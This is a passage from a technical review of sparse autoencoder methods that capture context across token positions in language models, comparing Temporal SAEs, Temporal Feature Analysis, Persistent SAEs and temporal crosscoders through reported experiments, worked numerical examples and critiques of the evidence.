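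Some features stayed active after the text they had responded to ended. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the language model was retaining earlier context. This is plausible because the encoder has no memory, so it can only detect an earlier topic if the current activation still contains it. However, a feature might also respond to something in the new text that its description does not cover. The plots show only the most active features on very few texts, so they illustrate the effect but not how common it is.

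### Comparing with a more distant token

The team also tested variants of the Temporal SAE on Pythia-160M. The table shows how each variant changed the accuracy of probes that use five features, compared with the standard design.

| Change to the design | Subject | Source question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair each token with a random one up to 24 tokens back | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
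| Put 50% of features in the high-level group | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Put 10% of features in the high-level group | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Use the bare similarity penalty | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

The more distant partner probably helps with the source question because it makes the loss strongly favour features that stay on for longer. If a feature stays on for 20 tokens at a time, it was also on at the previous token for 95% of the tokens where it is active. For a feature that stays on for 500 tokens, the figure is 99.8%, so the standard loss rewards the two almost equally. With a partner drawn uniformly from the previous 24 tokens, the figures are about 40% and 97%.

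The drop in part-of-speech accuracy probably has the same cause. Two neighbouring words often belong to one phrase, so a feature for a grammatical construction can satisfy the standard loss, but it will rarely still be active a dozen tokens later. The subject probe's results hardly changed, which suggests that the extra information helped more with identifying individual texts than with identifying the kind of text. Bhalla and colleagues recommend choosing the distance to suit the application. They also suggest using more than two groups, for sentences, paragraphs and books, though each would add to the computation needed for training.

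### Two measurements of smoothness

To check whether the high-level features really change more slowly, Bhalla and colleagues defined a smoothness score. For each of the $n$ features that become active in a text, they find the largest change in strength between two neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{t} \frac{|f_{j,t} - f_{j,t-1}|}{\lVert x_t - x_{t-1} \rVert_2},$$

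where $f_{j,t}$ is the strength of feature $j$ at token $t$. They average $\Delta$ over texts, and a lower score means smoother features. Luo and colleagues applied the same formula to the Temporal SAEs that they had trained themselves.

| Who measured | Pythia, high-level | Pythia, low-level | Gemma, high-level | Gemma, low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhalla and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
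| Luo and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The results agree on Gemma but are reversed on Pythia. Luo and colleagues give a margin of 0.01 for their figures, so measurement noise probably doesn't explain the reversal. Both teams used the same layer and the same number of active features, but their training differed slightly. Luo and colleagues used a version of Pythia trained on text without duplicates, and they weighted the reconstruction errors 0.2 for the high-level group and 0.8 for the other term, whereas the published formula weights them equally. Neither paper establishes which difference matters, or whether repeating a run with identical settings would give the same result.

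The smoothness score may be part of the problem, because it depends on the size of the largest jump and ignores how many jumps there are. Suppose one feature has strengths 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 over six tokens and another has 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, 4. If the activation changes by the same amount at every step, both features get the same score, although only the first is steady. A feature can also score as less smooth just because it is stronger. In the test with more distant partners, the score did not change, even though the codes became much better at identifying the source question.

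The contrastive loss and the smoothness score also measure different things. The loss uses the cosine similarity of whole codes, so a strong, steady feature can mask changes in weaker ones. For example, the codes (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1) have a similarity of 25/26, or about 0.96, even though two of their three features switch on or off. This change would barely affect the loss, but the smoothness score counts all three features equally. The high-level group on Pythia could therefore have had a low contrastive loss and still scored badly on smoothness.

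Bhalla and colleagues also tried other measures, apparently on Gemma. One is the ratio of the power in a feature's fast fluctuations to the power in its slow ones, which does not depend on how strong the feature is. With a wavelet decomposition, this ratio was 3.9 for the high-level group and 14.0 for the low-level group, against 7.9 and 9.2 for the corresponding parts of a Matryoshka SAE. With a Fourier transform, the ratios were 0.75 and 0.91, nearly the same as Matryoshka's 0.77 and 0.89. More than one measure therefore supports the separation on Gemma, but its size depends heavily on the measure used. Given the reversal on Pythia, one should not assume that a feature there is slow because it belongs to the high-level group.

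In both sets of results, the method also made little difference to the smoothness of the dictionary as a whole. Over all features in the original experiments, the Temporal SAE scored 0.12 on Pythia and 0.13 on Gemma, while BatchTopK scored 0.13 on both. On Gemma, and in the original run on Pythia, the loss seems mainly to have sorted features into a smoother group and a rougher one.

### How long the features last

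A feature can be smooth from one token to the next without lasting for a paragraph. When Luo and colleagues tested this, their persistence measure $R_j(\tau)$ did not clearly separate the high-level and low-level groups of the Temporal SAE.

This is a more serious challenge than the smoothness result, because the two groups are supposed to differ in persistence. It fits the calculation above, in which the standard loss rewards a feature nearly as much for lasting 20 tokens as for lasting 500. The low-level group also has no penalty for features that change slowly, so long-lasting features can end up there.

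However, $R_j(\tau)$ is based on the model's activation along a feature's direction, not on the strength the encoder assigns, so the high-level strengths could be steadier than the low-level ones even if the underlying signals last equally long. The finding is evidence against using the groups as labels for timescale, but it doesn't show whether the high-level codes are easier to read or contain more information about the subject.

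Luo and colleagues found that subject had a modest effect on the Temporal SAE's high-level features on Gemma. They joined passages on biology, physics, business ethics and government into one text and compared the codes of all its tokens, after subtracting the average code. The average similarity was 0.14 higher within a passage than between passages, while BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs showed almost no such difference. In a separate plot of the high-level features for five exam subjects, European history stood apart but the other four were mixed together. These results support the original claim that the loss brings out some information about subject, but the separation is less clean than the spliced-text plots suggest.

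### Concepts at scattered positions

Der and colleagues question the goal of keeping features the same on neighbouring tokens. They observe that features for concepts in per-token SAEs often activate at scattered positions instead of varying smoothly. If concepts behave this way, a loss that compares neighbouring tokens rewards the wrong pattern. They present this as motivation for their own method, which averages activations over a whole turn, and not as a measured result.

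A feature's activations can be scattered even when the underlying signal is not. In the earlier photosynthesis example, the feature did not activate on two words where the topic was as strong as ever. The persistence measurements on ordinary SAEs also suggest that much of the signal remains between activations. A loss that rewards consistency could fill these gaps.

The objection must be right for some concepts. A minor character in a story may come up once a page and leave no trace in most of the activations between mentions. The contrastive loss would give little reward to a feature for that character, so the feature would probably end up in the low-level group, where features don't have to be steady. The Temporal SAE could still represent the character, but someone who read only the high-level features would miss it.

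A test on a larger model shows another limit. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a Temporal SAE with 65,536 features on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about 9 billion parameters. They averaged its codes over each passage and used the averages to find another passage from the same document that shared few words with the first. The right passage was among the top five candidates 64.1% of the time, the best result among their SAEs that encode single tokens.

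The same Temporal SAE did much worse at recognizing a step in reasoning without its usual wording. Wang and colleagues looked for features that detect backtracking, where a writer gives up one plan and tries another, then rewrote the passages to remove cues such as "wait" while keeping the change of plan. The Temporal SAE's feature and BatchTopK's each detected fewer than 5% of the rewritten passages. Training a feature to stay on at the next token evidently did not make it respond to the change of plan itself. A feature that detects "wait" and stays on for the rest of the sentence would satisfy the contrastive loss just as well.

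## Separating what the context predicts from what is new

Temporal SAEs change only the training loss, while Lubana and colleagues' Temporal Feature Analysis also changes the encoder. It predicts as much of each activation as it can from earlier positions and encodes the remainder with an ordinary SAE. The limit on active features applies only to the remainder, so a topic that runs through a paragraph need not count toward the limit at every token. The ICLR version of the paper also calls this method a "Temporal SAE", but it is not the method of Bhalla and colleagues.

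### How the encoder works

The method describes an activation $x_t$ with two codes that share one dictionary $D$:

$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}.$$

Here $z_{p,t}$ is the predictable code and $z_{n,t}$ is the new code. To compute them, the encoder multiplies every activation by $D^\top$ and applies a small layer $\phi$ that sets negative values to zero, which gives each token a preliminary code. An attention layer $f$ compares the current token's preliminary code with those of all earlier tokens and gives each earlier token a weight. The weights add up to 1. The layer then passes the earlier codes through a learned matrix and adds them up according to their weights:

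$$z_{p,t} = f\big(\{\phi(D^\top x_1), \dots, \phi(D^\top x_{t-1})\},\ \phi(D^\top x_t)\big).$$

The predictable code has no sparsity limit. The encoder subtracts its contribution from the activation, and a TopK or BatchTopK rule $\sigma$ selects a few features for what remains:

$$z_{n,t} = \sigma\big(D^\top (x_t - D z_{p,t})\big).$$

Training adjusts all the parts together to minimise

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t - D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \mathcal{R}(z_{n,t}),$$

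where $\mathcal{R}$ is a sparsity penalty on the new code. With TopK or BatchTopK, the limit on the number of features takes its place.

The photosynthesis sentence shows how this can help. Suppose the dictionary has four perpendicular directions, one for plant biology and one each for the words "convert", "sunlight" and "energy". The preliminary codes are (3, 4, 0, 0) at "convert", (3, 0, 5, 0) at "sunlight" and (3, 0, 0, 6) at "energy". If the attention layer gives the two earlier words a weight of 0.5 each, their average is (3, 2, 2.5, 0), which has the right value for the topic but also has nonzero entries for both words. The learned matrix can remove entries that rarely carry over to later tokens, which leaves (3, 0, 0, 0). The remainder at "energy" is then (0, 0, 0, 6), which an SAE with one active feature encodes exactly. A per-token SAE with one active feature would keep the 6 and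 lose the topic, for a relative squared error of 9/45, or 20%.

The layer's attention weights depend on the current activation, so the "predictable" part is not a forecast from the past alone. In a text about both plants and taxes, the current activation can direct attention to the earlier sentences about plants. But the layer cannot simply copy the current activation, because only earlier positions contribute to the sum.

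The independence assumption of ordinary SAEs still applies, but only to the new codes. The total codes can depend on one another through the predictable part. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the new codes may not actually be independent. For example, when a story introduces a stranger, the next few tokens may all contain information that the context did not supply.

### Most of the length, little of the variance

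The team trained the method and several per-token SAEs on a billion activations from about halfway through Gemma-2-2B. They also trained a version with only the predictable code. The table gives the fraction of variance explained on three kinds of text.

| Model or part | Stories | Web pages | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
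| Its predictable part alone | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Its new part alone | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Version with only a predictable code | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The full method reconstructs about as well as the BatchTopK SAE. The method's predictable part contributes 74% to 81% of the reconstruction's norm, but only 11% to 17% of the variance.

The predictable part of an activation can make up most of its size but explain little of its variance, because variance measures only departures from the average. Suppose an activation is a single number with the values 12, 8, 11 and 9 at four tokens. The predictable part is 10 each time, and the new part is 2, −2, 1 and −1. Their average sizes are 10 and 1.5, so the predictable part makes up 87% of the total. But it never changes, so the new part explains all of the variance.

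Something similar probably happens in Gemma. If the normalised error and the variance explained follow the definitions given earlier, comparing them shows how much of the activations' squared length comes from their overall average. On stories, the error is 0.139 of the squared length and 0.27 of the variance, so the variance is about half of the squared length and the average activation accounts for the other half. On web pages, the average accounts for about a third. The average is predictable from any context, so the predictable code's large share of the length overstates how much the method learns from a particular text.

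The version with only a predictable code explained more than twice as much variance as the predictable part of the full method, so some of what the full method puts in the new code could have come from the context. The loss does not discourage this, because it measures only the error of the sum. "New" therefore only loosely describes what the SAE encodes.

The new part alone has a normalised error of about 4, which is hard to explain because reconstructing every activation as zero would give an error of only 1. Lubana and colleagues also report that the errors of the two parts are nearly perpendicular, in which case their sizes should add up to roughly 1, or at most about 2. The published values add up to more than 4, so the exact shares may be unreliable.

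### Slow signals and events in stories

The predictable and new codes differ most clearly from per-token SAEs when each is compared with the slow and fast parts of the activations. The predictable code scored 0.75 on the slow part and 0.18 on the fast part, while the new code scored 0.19 and 0.75. Per-token SAEs scored about 0.35 and 0.54.

In this test, "slow" means only that a pattern takes about 20 tokens (roughly a sentence) or longer to repeat, and the stories had at most 100 tokens. The architecture also favours slow codes. If the attention layer spreads its weights evenly over 50 earlier tokens, moving one token forward changes only about a fiftieth of the sum. Comparing the result with a running average of an ordinary SAE's codes would therefore help show how much of it comes from averaging alone.

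The team drew similarity maps to see what the predictable code contains. A similarity map is a square grid in which each cell gives the cosine similarity between the codes at two tokens, so a stretch of text with similar codes appears as a bright block. In one short story, a baby finds a case of jewels in a shop and wraps it up to show his parents, and the predictable code produced blocks that roughly matched the events. A standard clustering algorithm mostly grouped tokens by wording when applied to the SAE codes, such as the occurrences of "and" throughout the story, but grouped neighbouring tokens from the same event when applied to the predictable code.

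For a larger test, the team had GPT-5 write 50 stories with abrupt changes of event and label the boundaries. In one, two girls are looking at the stars when one opens a laptop and types a Python program. The team subtracted the average code, then compared pairs of tokens from the same event with pairs from different events. The predictable code was much more similar within events than across them, while the new code and the SAE codes generally had low similarity between tokens.

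This is promising, but the test is easy in two ways. A switch from prose to Python changes the format as well as the event. Tokens from the same event are also closer together on average than tokens from different events, so any representation that drifts slowly would do well even if it missed every boundary. Comparing pairs of tokens at equal distances would show whether the representation changes at event boundaries or only drifts.

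The blocks were fairly robust to noise. As the team added more random noise to the activations, the blocks in the maps of the predictable code became fewer and larger, which suggests that the code represents events at more than one scale. With enough noise, the SAEs' explained variance fell to about zero, while that of Temporal Feature Analysis declined more slowly. The team repeated some of the experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and found similar patterns, although training for that model was incomplete.

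### Sentences that mislead the reader

In "The old man the boat", most readers first take "the old man" as the subject. The sentence makes sense only if "the old" is the subject and "man" is the verb. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence. The team had GPT-5 write 50 such sentences, each with an unambiguous control such as "The sailors man the boat". The team then averaged the codes over the subject, the verb and the object, and measured how similar the averages were.

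They reasoned that a model cannot determine the right reading until it reaches the object, so its activations should represent both readings before then. The similarity between verb and subject should therefore be about the same in a garden-path sentence and its control. It was for the predictable code (0.47 and 0.44) but not for BatchTopK (0.05 and 0.44). In the similarity maps, the predictable code also linked "man" with "the boat", as the correct reading requires, while the SAE codes matched the misleading reading.

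Lubana and colleagues conclude that the method parses these sentences correctly, but their evidence is weak. A code that mostly averages the context would also change little when one word changes, so the stability of the method's code across the two versions does not show that it represents grammar. The code may also link "man" with "the boat" only because they are next to each other and share most of their context. The language model processes "man" before "the boat", so nothing it computes at "man" can depend on how the sentence ends. A stronger test would use sentences in which the correct reading joins words that are far apart and separates neighbouring words.

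### A map that exists only in the prompt

The preprint includes a task by Park and colleagues that the ICLR version omits. Nine unrelated words, such as "apple" and "car", occupy the squares of a three-by-three grid. A random walk between neighbouring squares generates a 500-token sequence from the word at each square visited. The grid is new to the model, but after enough steps the model predicts words next to the current one on the grid. Projecting the model's activations onto two well-chosen directions makes the grid visible.

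The predictable code reproduced the grid clearly, while the SAE codes and the new code reproduced it only partly. Averaging could again explain some of this. A random walk visits neighbouring squares one after another, so averaging the codes of recent tokens gives neighbouring squares similar codes even if the model has learned nothing about the grid.

The team therefore also intervened on the model, replacing the representation of the last token with that of a different square and checking whether the model then predicted that square's neighbours. With the predictable code, this worked for four of the nine squares. The new code worked for two of those four, and the SAE codes for essentially none. The result is modest, but it is evidence of more than resemblance, because the intervention changed the model's predictions as expected. This is the only intervention in the paper, and the team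 leaves systematic tests of this kind to future work.

### User and assistant

The dialogue analysis comes closest to capturing a property of a whole turn. The team ran the first 350 tokens of each of 1,000 UltraChat conversations through the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. They had trained all the encoders on the original model, so the analysis also tested whether the methods carry over to the chat version. They then used UMAP, which arranges vectors on a plane so that similar ones lie close together.

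Only the predictable code clearly separated user tokens from assistant tokens and arranged the tokens smoothly from early to late. In one conversation, it traced a nearly straight path, with a tortuosity of 2.0. Tortuosity is higher for paths that wind more, and it was 24.8 for the raw activations and between 26 and 33 for the SAE codes and the new code.

However, most of these conversations had only one exchange within the first 350 tokens. The user's tokens came early and the assistant's came late, so a code that only tracked position would also separate the speakers. Longer conversations in which the speakers alternate many times would settle whether the code tracks speaker or position. The analysis concerns who is speaking, which the chat format already marks, not what a turn does, such as refusing a request.

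### Reading a dense code

The predictable code is hard to read as a list of features because it has no sparsity limit. When Luo and colleagues trained the method on Gemma-2-2B with 20 new features per token, the sum of the two codes had about 3,700 non-zero entries per token. A 1,000-token reply would have about 3.7 million non-zero entries, compared with 20,000 for a per-token SAE with 20 active features per token.

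Keeping only the largest entries does not solve the problem. The table shows the variance explained on Gemma when the decoder uses only the entries that contribute most.

| Entries used per token | Temporal Feature Analysis | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| 320 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| All | 0.62 | 0.73 |

This is why Lubana and colleagues interpret the predictable code using similarity maps and clusters. A map can show that tokens 40 to 75 belong together, but someone still has to read the text to find out what they have in common.

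The predictable code mainly used about 2,000 dictionary entries and the new code about 8,000 others, although the training loss did not require them to divide the dictionary. The predictable code may also have a simple underlying structure, because it varied along only about 20 to 30 effective directions, compared with about 400 for the new code. If researchers could name those directions, the predictable code might become readable. However, the directions need not match individual dictionary entries, and the paper does not attempt to interpret them.

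The new code is sparse, so the usual tools work on it. Lubana and colleagues show features for optimism, manipulation, universities and slang, which look much like those of an ordinary SAE. Luo and colleagues found that the new code had lower automated interpretation scores than BatchTopK, with 0.74 against 0.91 on Pythia-160M and 0.78 against 0.87 on Gemma. They give a margin of 0.05 for the new code's scores, so the gap on Pythia is more convincing than the gap on Gemma.

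### A billion parameters and a new puzzle

The attention layer works on codes with 16,384 entries, so its four square matrices have 4 × 16,384², or about 1.07 billion, parameters, which matches the number that Luo and colleagues count. That is more than six times as many parameters as Pythia-160M, one of the language models it helps to describe. The whole method is 43 times the size of a standard SAE on Pythia and 15 times on Gemma. A smaller layer may be enough, since Lubana and colleagues reached similar reconstruction quality after reducing the dimensions of its matrices.

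The two teams disagree about reconstruction. Luo and colleagues trained every method on the same number of tokens and found that Temporal Feature Analysis explained 62% of the variance on Gemma, compared with 73% for BatchTopK, and 91% on Pythia, compared with 94%. Luo and colleagues were evaluating a competitor to their own method, so they had less reason to tune it. A layer with a billion parameters may also need more data than an SAE does.

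Unstable training is another possible reason. Lubana and colleagues describe the two codes as competing during training. The new code contributes most of the reconstruction at first, because reconstructing an activation is easier than predicting it. After an unstable phase, the predictable code contributes most. In some runs the new code then suddenly became dominant again, and the predictable code contributed almost nothing. This was rare on Gemma but frequent on Llama until the team replaced TopK with BatchTopK. They suggest a loss that trains the predictable code to reconstruct the activation alone and the new code to reconstruct only the remainder, which would stop the two from competing.

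A more basic objection is that a dictionary with attention recreates the problem it was supposed to solve. Attention is one of the parts of a language model that researchers want to explain, and an SAE is useful because its encoder is simple enough to trace a feature's strength to a single activation and a single direction. With attention in the dictionary, explaining why the predictable code at "energy" contains plant biology would require finding out which earlier tokens received weight, why, and what the learned matrix did to their codes.

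The added layer is easier to study than a whole language model because it is a single layer whose weights can be inspected. On several texts, those weights formed blocks that seemed to match parts of events. But the weights belong to the added layer, not the language model. This matters less if researchers use the similarity maps only to suggest where a passage begins and ends, because a reader can check those boundaries without understanding the layer.

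## Giving the dictionary memory or a window of positions

Lubana and colleagues brought earlier text into the code with an attention layer of about a billion parameters. Persistent SAEs, designed by Luo and colleagues, bring it in with one extra number per feature, which sets how quickly its memory decays. Temporal crosscoders, another 2026 design, compute one code from several neighbouring activations at once, without memory. In either of these last two designs, a single feature can cover more than one token.

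### A running state for each feature

A Persistent SAE starts out like a BatchTopK SAE. Its encoder takes the current activation and produces a sparse code $a^{(t)}$ with about 20 active features. The decoder does not use this code directly. Instead, each feature $j$ has a state $h_j$, which mixes its own previous value with the new entry:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}, \qquad \hat{x}^{(t)} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,h^{(t)} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

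The coefficient $\lambda_j$ lies between 0 and 0.999. Training fits a separate value for each feature, along with the encoder and decoder, to reduce the reconstruction error. No term in the loss rewards slow features, and nobody chooses them beforehand. A feature with $\lambda_j = 0$ has no memory and works as it would in an ordinary SAE.

The table applies the formula to the plant-biology feature from the photosynthesis example. The topic had a strength of 3 at all five words, but a per-token SAE missed the feature at two of them. The state starts at zero.

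| Word | New entry | State with λ = 0.5 | State with λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| plants | 3 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| convert | 0 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| sunlight | 0 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| into | 3 | 1.69 | 0.52 |
| energy | 3 | 2.34 | 0.77 |

The memory fills the gaps, but the states are too low because the factor $(1-\lambda_j)$ scales down each new entry. The squared errors add up to 18 without memory, 16.4 with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 33.5 with $\lambda = 0.9$. The factor ensures that a feature that receives 3 at every token settles at 3, whatever its coefficient, but it also makes a feature with a long memory slow to start.

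A large isolated entry would work much better. If the encoder produced 30 at "plants" and nothing afterwards, the states with $\lambda = 0.9$ would be 3, 2.7, 2.43, 2.19 and 1.97, and the squared errors would add up to only 2.1. One sparse entry would then represent the topic across five words. But the encoder receives the current activation, not the state. The topic is as strong at "convert" as at "plants", so the encoder cannot detect that the state already contains it, and a second entry of 30 would push the state up to 5.7.

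Where slow features become active may be related to this. Luo and colleagues sorted the features into five groups by $\lambda_j$ and compared how often each group was active at six kinds of token, including nouns, verbs and punctuation, with how common those tokens are. The fastest features were active more often than expected at nouns, and the slowest at punctuation and conjunctions. The team cites other research in which such tokens carry a lot of information about context. Another possible reason is that punctuation comes at intervals, so an encoder that records topics mainly at commas and full stops can refresh the state periodically without having access to it.

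That explanation is speculative, but the new entries of slow features do change a lot from token to token. On the smoothness score, where lower means smoother, the new entries of the slowest 1% of features scored 0.21 on Pythia-160M and 0.26 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.15 and 0.14 for the codes of a BatchTopK SAE. Those features' states scored 0.05 and 0.03. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that slow states are smooth partly because the formula shrinks every change.

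The limit on active features applies to new entries, not the state. Because states fade gradually, many features still have small non-zero states at any token. On average, 476 states are non-zero on Pythia and 560 on Gemma, although the encoder adds only 22 or 23 entries per token. A reply of 1,000 tokens therefore has about half a million non-zero states. Most of them add little to the variance explained. On Gemma, a decoder that uses only the 40 largest explains 71.8% of the variance, compared with 72.5% for one that uses them all. Readers still have to choose between interpreting the few, scattered entries and the many states, which are steadier.

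### How long the memory lasts

Without new entries, a state halves after $\ln 0.5 / \ln \lambda_j$ tokens. This half-life rises very steeply as $\lambda_j$ approaches 1.

| Coefficient | Where it occurs | Half-life in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | Median feature, Pythia-160M | 0.3 |
| 0.44 | 95th percentile, Pythia-160M | 0.8 |
| 0.62 | 95th percentile, Pythia-12B | 1.5 |
| 0.92 | Slowest of ten published examples, Gemma-2-2B | 8 |
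| 0.99 | For comparison | 69 |
| 0.999 | Upper limit in the design | 693 |

The design allows memories of hundreds of tokens, but training produced few, if any. At least 95% of the features on Pythia-160M lose more than half of their state by the next token. Even a slow feature may keep its state only for the length of a clause.

Percentiles understate the role of the slow features because they give a rarely used feature the same weight as a dominant one. During training, Luo and colleagues tracked the share of the state's total size that came from the previous token, which settled at about 0.5 on Pythia and between 0.65 and 0.70 on Gemma. When the total size is stable, this share is an average of the coefficients weighted by the strength of each state, so the slower features must account for a much larger share of the total size than of the number of features. Even a coefficient of 0.7 gives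 a half-life of only about two tokens.

The length of the training sequences does not seem to be what keeps the memories short. When the team varied the length from 32 to 512 tokens on Pythia-160M, the median coefficient rose only from 0.12 to 0.15, and the 95th percentile from 0.39 to 0.50. The training data came in sequences of 256 tokens, which does give training little chance to learn a coefficient at the upper limit. A feature with that coefficient would need 693 tokens to lose half its state, and starting from zero it would reach only 23% of a constant input by the end of a sequence. Changing the initial coefficients also made little difference, although the highest constant value the team tried was 0.9, which gives a half-life of less than seven tokens.

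These figures are compatible with the longer persistence that the same team measured in ordinary SAEs, where about a quarter of a feature's one-token signal was left after 64 tokens. A state with a coefficient of 0.92 keeps less than 1% over that distance. The results can differ this much because a memory improves the reconstruction only if the current activation lacks something that an earlier code contained, and the correction experiment found very little missing information of this kind.

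The coefficients are still useful for ranking features, because features with larger coefficients also had signals that persisted longer in the language model. This relationship became clearer as the team gave more features their own coefficient. With a single coefficient for the whole dictionary, training set it to about 0.04, which is almost no memory. A coefficient describes how much the decoder gains from old entries, so a value of 0.9 doesn't mean that the concept lasts for seven tokens, and it may last much longer.

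Features had longer memories in larger language models. Across ten models, the rank correlation between model size and the median coefficient was 0.93, and within the Pythia family the median rose from 0.13 at 160 million parameters to 0.34 at 12 billion. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models retain more long-range context, but they have not tested this. Even in the 12-billion-parameter model, the median feature has a half-life of less than one token.

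### Reconstruction and readability

Adding memory barely worsens reconstruction. Persistent SAEs explained 93% of the variance on Pythia, compared with 94% for BatchTopK, and both explained 73% on Gemma. An earlier version of the paper reported a larger gap on Gemma, 66% against 72%. The Persistent SAE used about three more new entries per token than BatchTopK did. If the decoder uses only the 20 largest values, the Persistent SAE explains 69% on Gemma and BatchTopK explains 72%, so a small part of the current result depends on the smaller values.

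Slow features got lower interpretation scores than fast ones:

| Features | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent SAE, slowest 1% | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Persistent SAE, fastest 50% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| BatchTopK SAE, all | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Fast features responded to strings such as "U.S. Pat. No.", the phrase "all of" and the start of a database command. The descriptions of slow features were broader, and included cosmology, ethnic conflict and self-acceptance in stories of personal growth. Luo and colleagues argue that the test does not suit slow features, because the judge has to predict activity at particular tokens, whereas the evidence for a broad subject is spread over the text.

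That is plausible, especially because the test scored the new entries $a^{(t)}$, which have no memory, rather than the states. If the entries of a cosmology feature tend to fall on punctuation, a judge who knows that the feature is about cosmology still has to guess which commas activate it. The low scores therefore don't show whether the states are hard to interpret. To find out, one would have to describe a feature from its states over whole passages and ask the judge to predict the passages where the state is high.

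Three of the five slow features shown for Pythia have coefficients of 0.37 or 0.38. The paper places them in the slowest 1%, but these values are below the model's 95th percentile of 0.44. The features may come from a different training run. Either way, coefficients this low give a half-life of 0.7 tokens, which is too short for memory to explain why those features respond to muscle cars or the weather.

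### Following the subject of a text

The main test of the states used exam questions from MMLU. Luo and colleagues joined segments of equal length from different subjects, so the subject changed abruptly at each boundary, and trained a linear classifier to predict the subject at every token. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a token from a given subject gets a higher score for that subject than a token from another one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

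They also tested whether an ordinary SAE would do as well if its codes were averaged afterwards. They kept the encoder of a BatchTopK SAE fixed and applied the same running-average formula to its codes, with either one coefficient for all features or learned ones. The table shows the results on Gemma. Where codes were averaged, the variance explained is for a decoder that the team retrained to use the averages.

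| Representation | Variance explained | AUC with 1% of features | AUC with all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK codes | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Running average, λ = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Running average, λ = 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Running average, λ = 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Running average, learned λ | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

With only 1% of the dictionary, or 164 features, the Persistent SAE is far ahead. The team chose its slowest features, which worked nearly as well as the most informative ones picked using the subject labels. In plots of the same kind of data, the subjects formed separate clusters for the slowest 1% and became steadily more mixed as faster features were added. This is useful in practice because a small group of features holds most of the information about subject and can be found without labels.

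The comparison is slightly uneven, because the team chose the 1% of features from the BatchTopK codes and the fixed averages at random, and most features in a large dictionary have nothing to do with the five subjects. The average with learned coefficients is a fairer comparison, since the team also ranked its features from slow to fast, and it reached only 0.56. That supports their view that the encoder and the timescales have to be learned together. But they did not try ranking features by measured persistence, $R_j(\tau)$, in combination with a fixed average of 0.9.

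With the whole dictionary, simple averaging does better. An ordinary SAE whose codes are averaged with $\lambda = 0.9$ reaches 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the Persistent SAE. The averaged codes reconstruct poorly, but a researcher could keep the original codes for reconstruction and use the averages only to recognize the passage's subject. For that purpose, the reason to train a new kind of SAE is that it needs few features, not that it captures more information.

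In the text that joined four subjects, the Persistent SAE's slow states were 0.57 more similar within passages than between them, compared with 0.14 for the Temporal SAE's high-level codes. The gap was only 0.03 for the new entries of the same Persistent SAE features, so nearly all of the structure comes from accumulation over tokens. But this is a single text, and any running average makes nearby tokens more alike. The classifier results are better evidence because the classifier was tested on documents it wasn't trained on.

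Another experiment suggests that a subject is spread over groups of features that repeatedly reactivate. For each feature, Luo and colleagues found the eight "partners" that were most often active within 16 tokens of it, relative to chance. They then followed one document with a new one on the same subject or a different one. The partners were more active when the subject continued, even 128 to 256 tokens into the new document. Matched random features showed no such difference, and the feature itself showed a smaller one. A half-life of eight tokens cannot explain an effect at that distance, so the new document must be reactivating the features. The team similarly attributes the lasting signal in its prompt injection test partly to old entries and partly to renewed activity.

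A Persistent SAE can't delete a subject from its state when the text moves on to another. New entries are never negative, so they can't lower a feature's state, and the old subject fades at the rate set by the feature's coefficient. With a half-life of eight tokens, about a quarter of the state is left 16 tokens into the next subject. This delay is harmless in a long passage on one subject, such as a page on tax law, but can be a problem in a dialogue of short messages.

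### One code for several positions

*Crosscoding Through Time: Sparse Feature Discovery Across Sequence Positions* (ICML 2026) introduced temporal crosscoders. A different paper from 2025, also titled *Crosscoding Through Time*, studies how linguistic features emerge during pretraining. Its crosscoder joins activations from two or three saved versions of a model, so "time" there means training time.

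The crosscoders of Lindsey and colleagues compute one code from activations at several layers. If $w$ neighbouring positions take the place of the layers, their formulas become

$$f^{(t)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=0}^{w-1} W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{i}\,x^{(t+i)} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{(t+i)} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{i}\,f^{(t)} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{i}.$$

Each feature has one strength for the whole window and a direction for each position in it. A topic feature could have nearly the same direction at all $w$ positions, so a single entry would account for the topic across the window. A feature for "the process by which" could have four different directions, one for each word. A per-token SAE can't do this because each of its features has only one direction.

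The flexibility requires more weights, and in this form their number grows in proportion to the window. An SAE with 16,384 features on Gemma-2-2B has 75.5 million parameters, so a window of five positions needs about 378 million and a window of 15 about 1.1 billion, roughly as many as Temporal Feature Analysis. To cover a chat message of 170 tokens, the crosscoder would need nearly 13 billion, several times as many as the language model has. Training also takes longer with more inputs. In the paper on pretraining, crosscoders took about six hours to train on one GPU with two versions of a model and closer to twelve with three.

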